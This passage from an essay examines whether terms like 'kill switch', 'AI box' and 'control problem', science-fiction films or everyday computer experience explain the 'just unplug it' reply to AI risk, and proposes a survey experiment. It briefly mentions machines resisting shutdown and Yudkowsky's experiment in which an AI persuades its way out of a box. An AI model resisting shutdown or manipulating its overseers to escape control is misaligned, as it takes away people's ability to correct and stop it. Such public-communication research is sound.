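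Bourgon came closer than Yudkowsky or Christiano to admitting that a phrase could mislead people about switches. But he didn't say that it had led anyone to dismiss AI risk, and he and ControlAI both kept the image. A short name may still get more attention than an accurate but forgettable one, even if it needs correcting.

### Films, ordinary computers and vague warnings

The misreadings may instead come from films. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against the AI Kill Switch Act, says that science-fiction scenarios inspired the bill. To introduce a University of Cambridge paper on ways of controlling AI, PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions* mentioned a big red emergency button and Skynet, the hostile computer in the Terminator films. As with the "big red button" headlines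 of 2016, an image from fiction helped interest readers in a technical proposal.

But films are inconsistent about whether the switch will work. The astronaut in *2001* disconnects HAL, whereas in *Terminator 2* Skynet attacks humanity because its operators try to pull the plug. Films probably do more to make people imagine one malicious machine than to convince them it would be easy to stop.

Warnings that don't explain how a machine would become dangerous may encourage the retort more directly. In the comments on *Should we fear AI?* (2015), a sceptical blogger complained about Elon Musk's remark that with AI "we are summoning the demon". The blogger thought Musk and Stephen Hawking were worried about evil AIs, with no nuanced concern about unintended consequences, and that most readers had the same worry because of science-fiction films. Unlike a demon, a computer would need a reason to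 do harm and a way to get past its owner, so a listener who hears of neither has good grounds to ask why people can't turn it off.

Several early warnings had this gap. Turing expected machines to take control at some stage but didn't explain how, and Omohundro's account of why a machine might resist shutdown appeared only in 2007. Yudkowsky did name a mechanism, persuasion, in 2002, but he kept what he said secret. This protected his experiment from people who would say they would never have fallen for it, but it also left sceptics to take the most important part on trust.

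Everyday experience with faulty computers is a simpler explanation than any of these. It explains why the retort appeared soon after the first electronic computers and has persisted whatever the problem was called. It also explains why Russell heard it from AI researchers, who knew the technical vocabulary but had also stopped many programs themselves. It doesn't explain why anyone would think Bostrom was proposing containment as the solution, so the wording may still have caused that misreading.

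### How much to blame the wording

Talk of boxes and control almost certainly did not create the "just unplug it" reply. It probably made the idea of a single guarded machine more familiar to people who followed the debate, but ordinary experience with computers likely had a much larger effect. It may also have led many readers to mistake containment for Bostrom's main proposal, but there is little support for this, since the clearest examples are headings in popular summaries. The case against the term "kill switch" is stronger. It is fairly likely to mislead people about how they could stop an AI system, because even its supporters have to explain that it isn't really a switch.

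These judgements rest mostly on dates, a few reviews and the impressions of people who took part in the debate. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* argues that metaphors can strongly affect how societies develop and regulate a technology. That makes it plausible that talk of control and containment encouraged these misreadings, but doesn't show how much. A collection of public replies to warnings about AI, with their dates, would help, especially if it showed whether people said "just unplug it" more often after reading about AI boxes. It couldn't fully separate the effect of the wording from the effects of changes in the technology or of differences between people who read about AI boxes and people who don't.

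An experiment could test whether the terms invite these misreadings. Researchers could randomly assign people to four groups and give the first three the same short account of AI risk in different terms. One group would read about a "control problem" and boxes, another about "alignment", and a third would get a plain description without either. The fourth would get the plain description plus a paragraph explaining that many copies of a model run in several data centres. The researchers would then ask everyone, without mentioning a switch, what people should do about a dangerous AI.

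Suppose 40% of people who read the plain description would suggest turning the machine off, and talk of control and boxes would raise this to 50%. The researchers would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the terms made no difference but the paragraph about copies did, describing the machine better would help more than renaming the problem.
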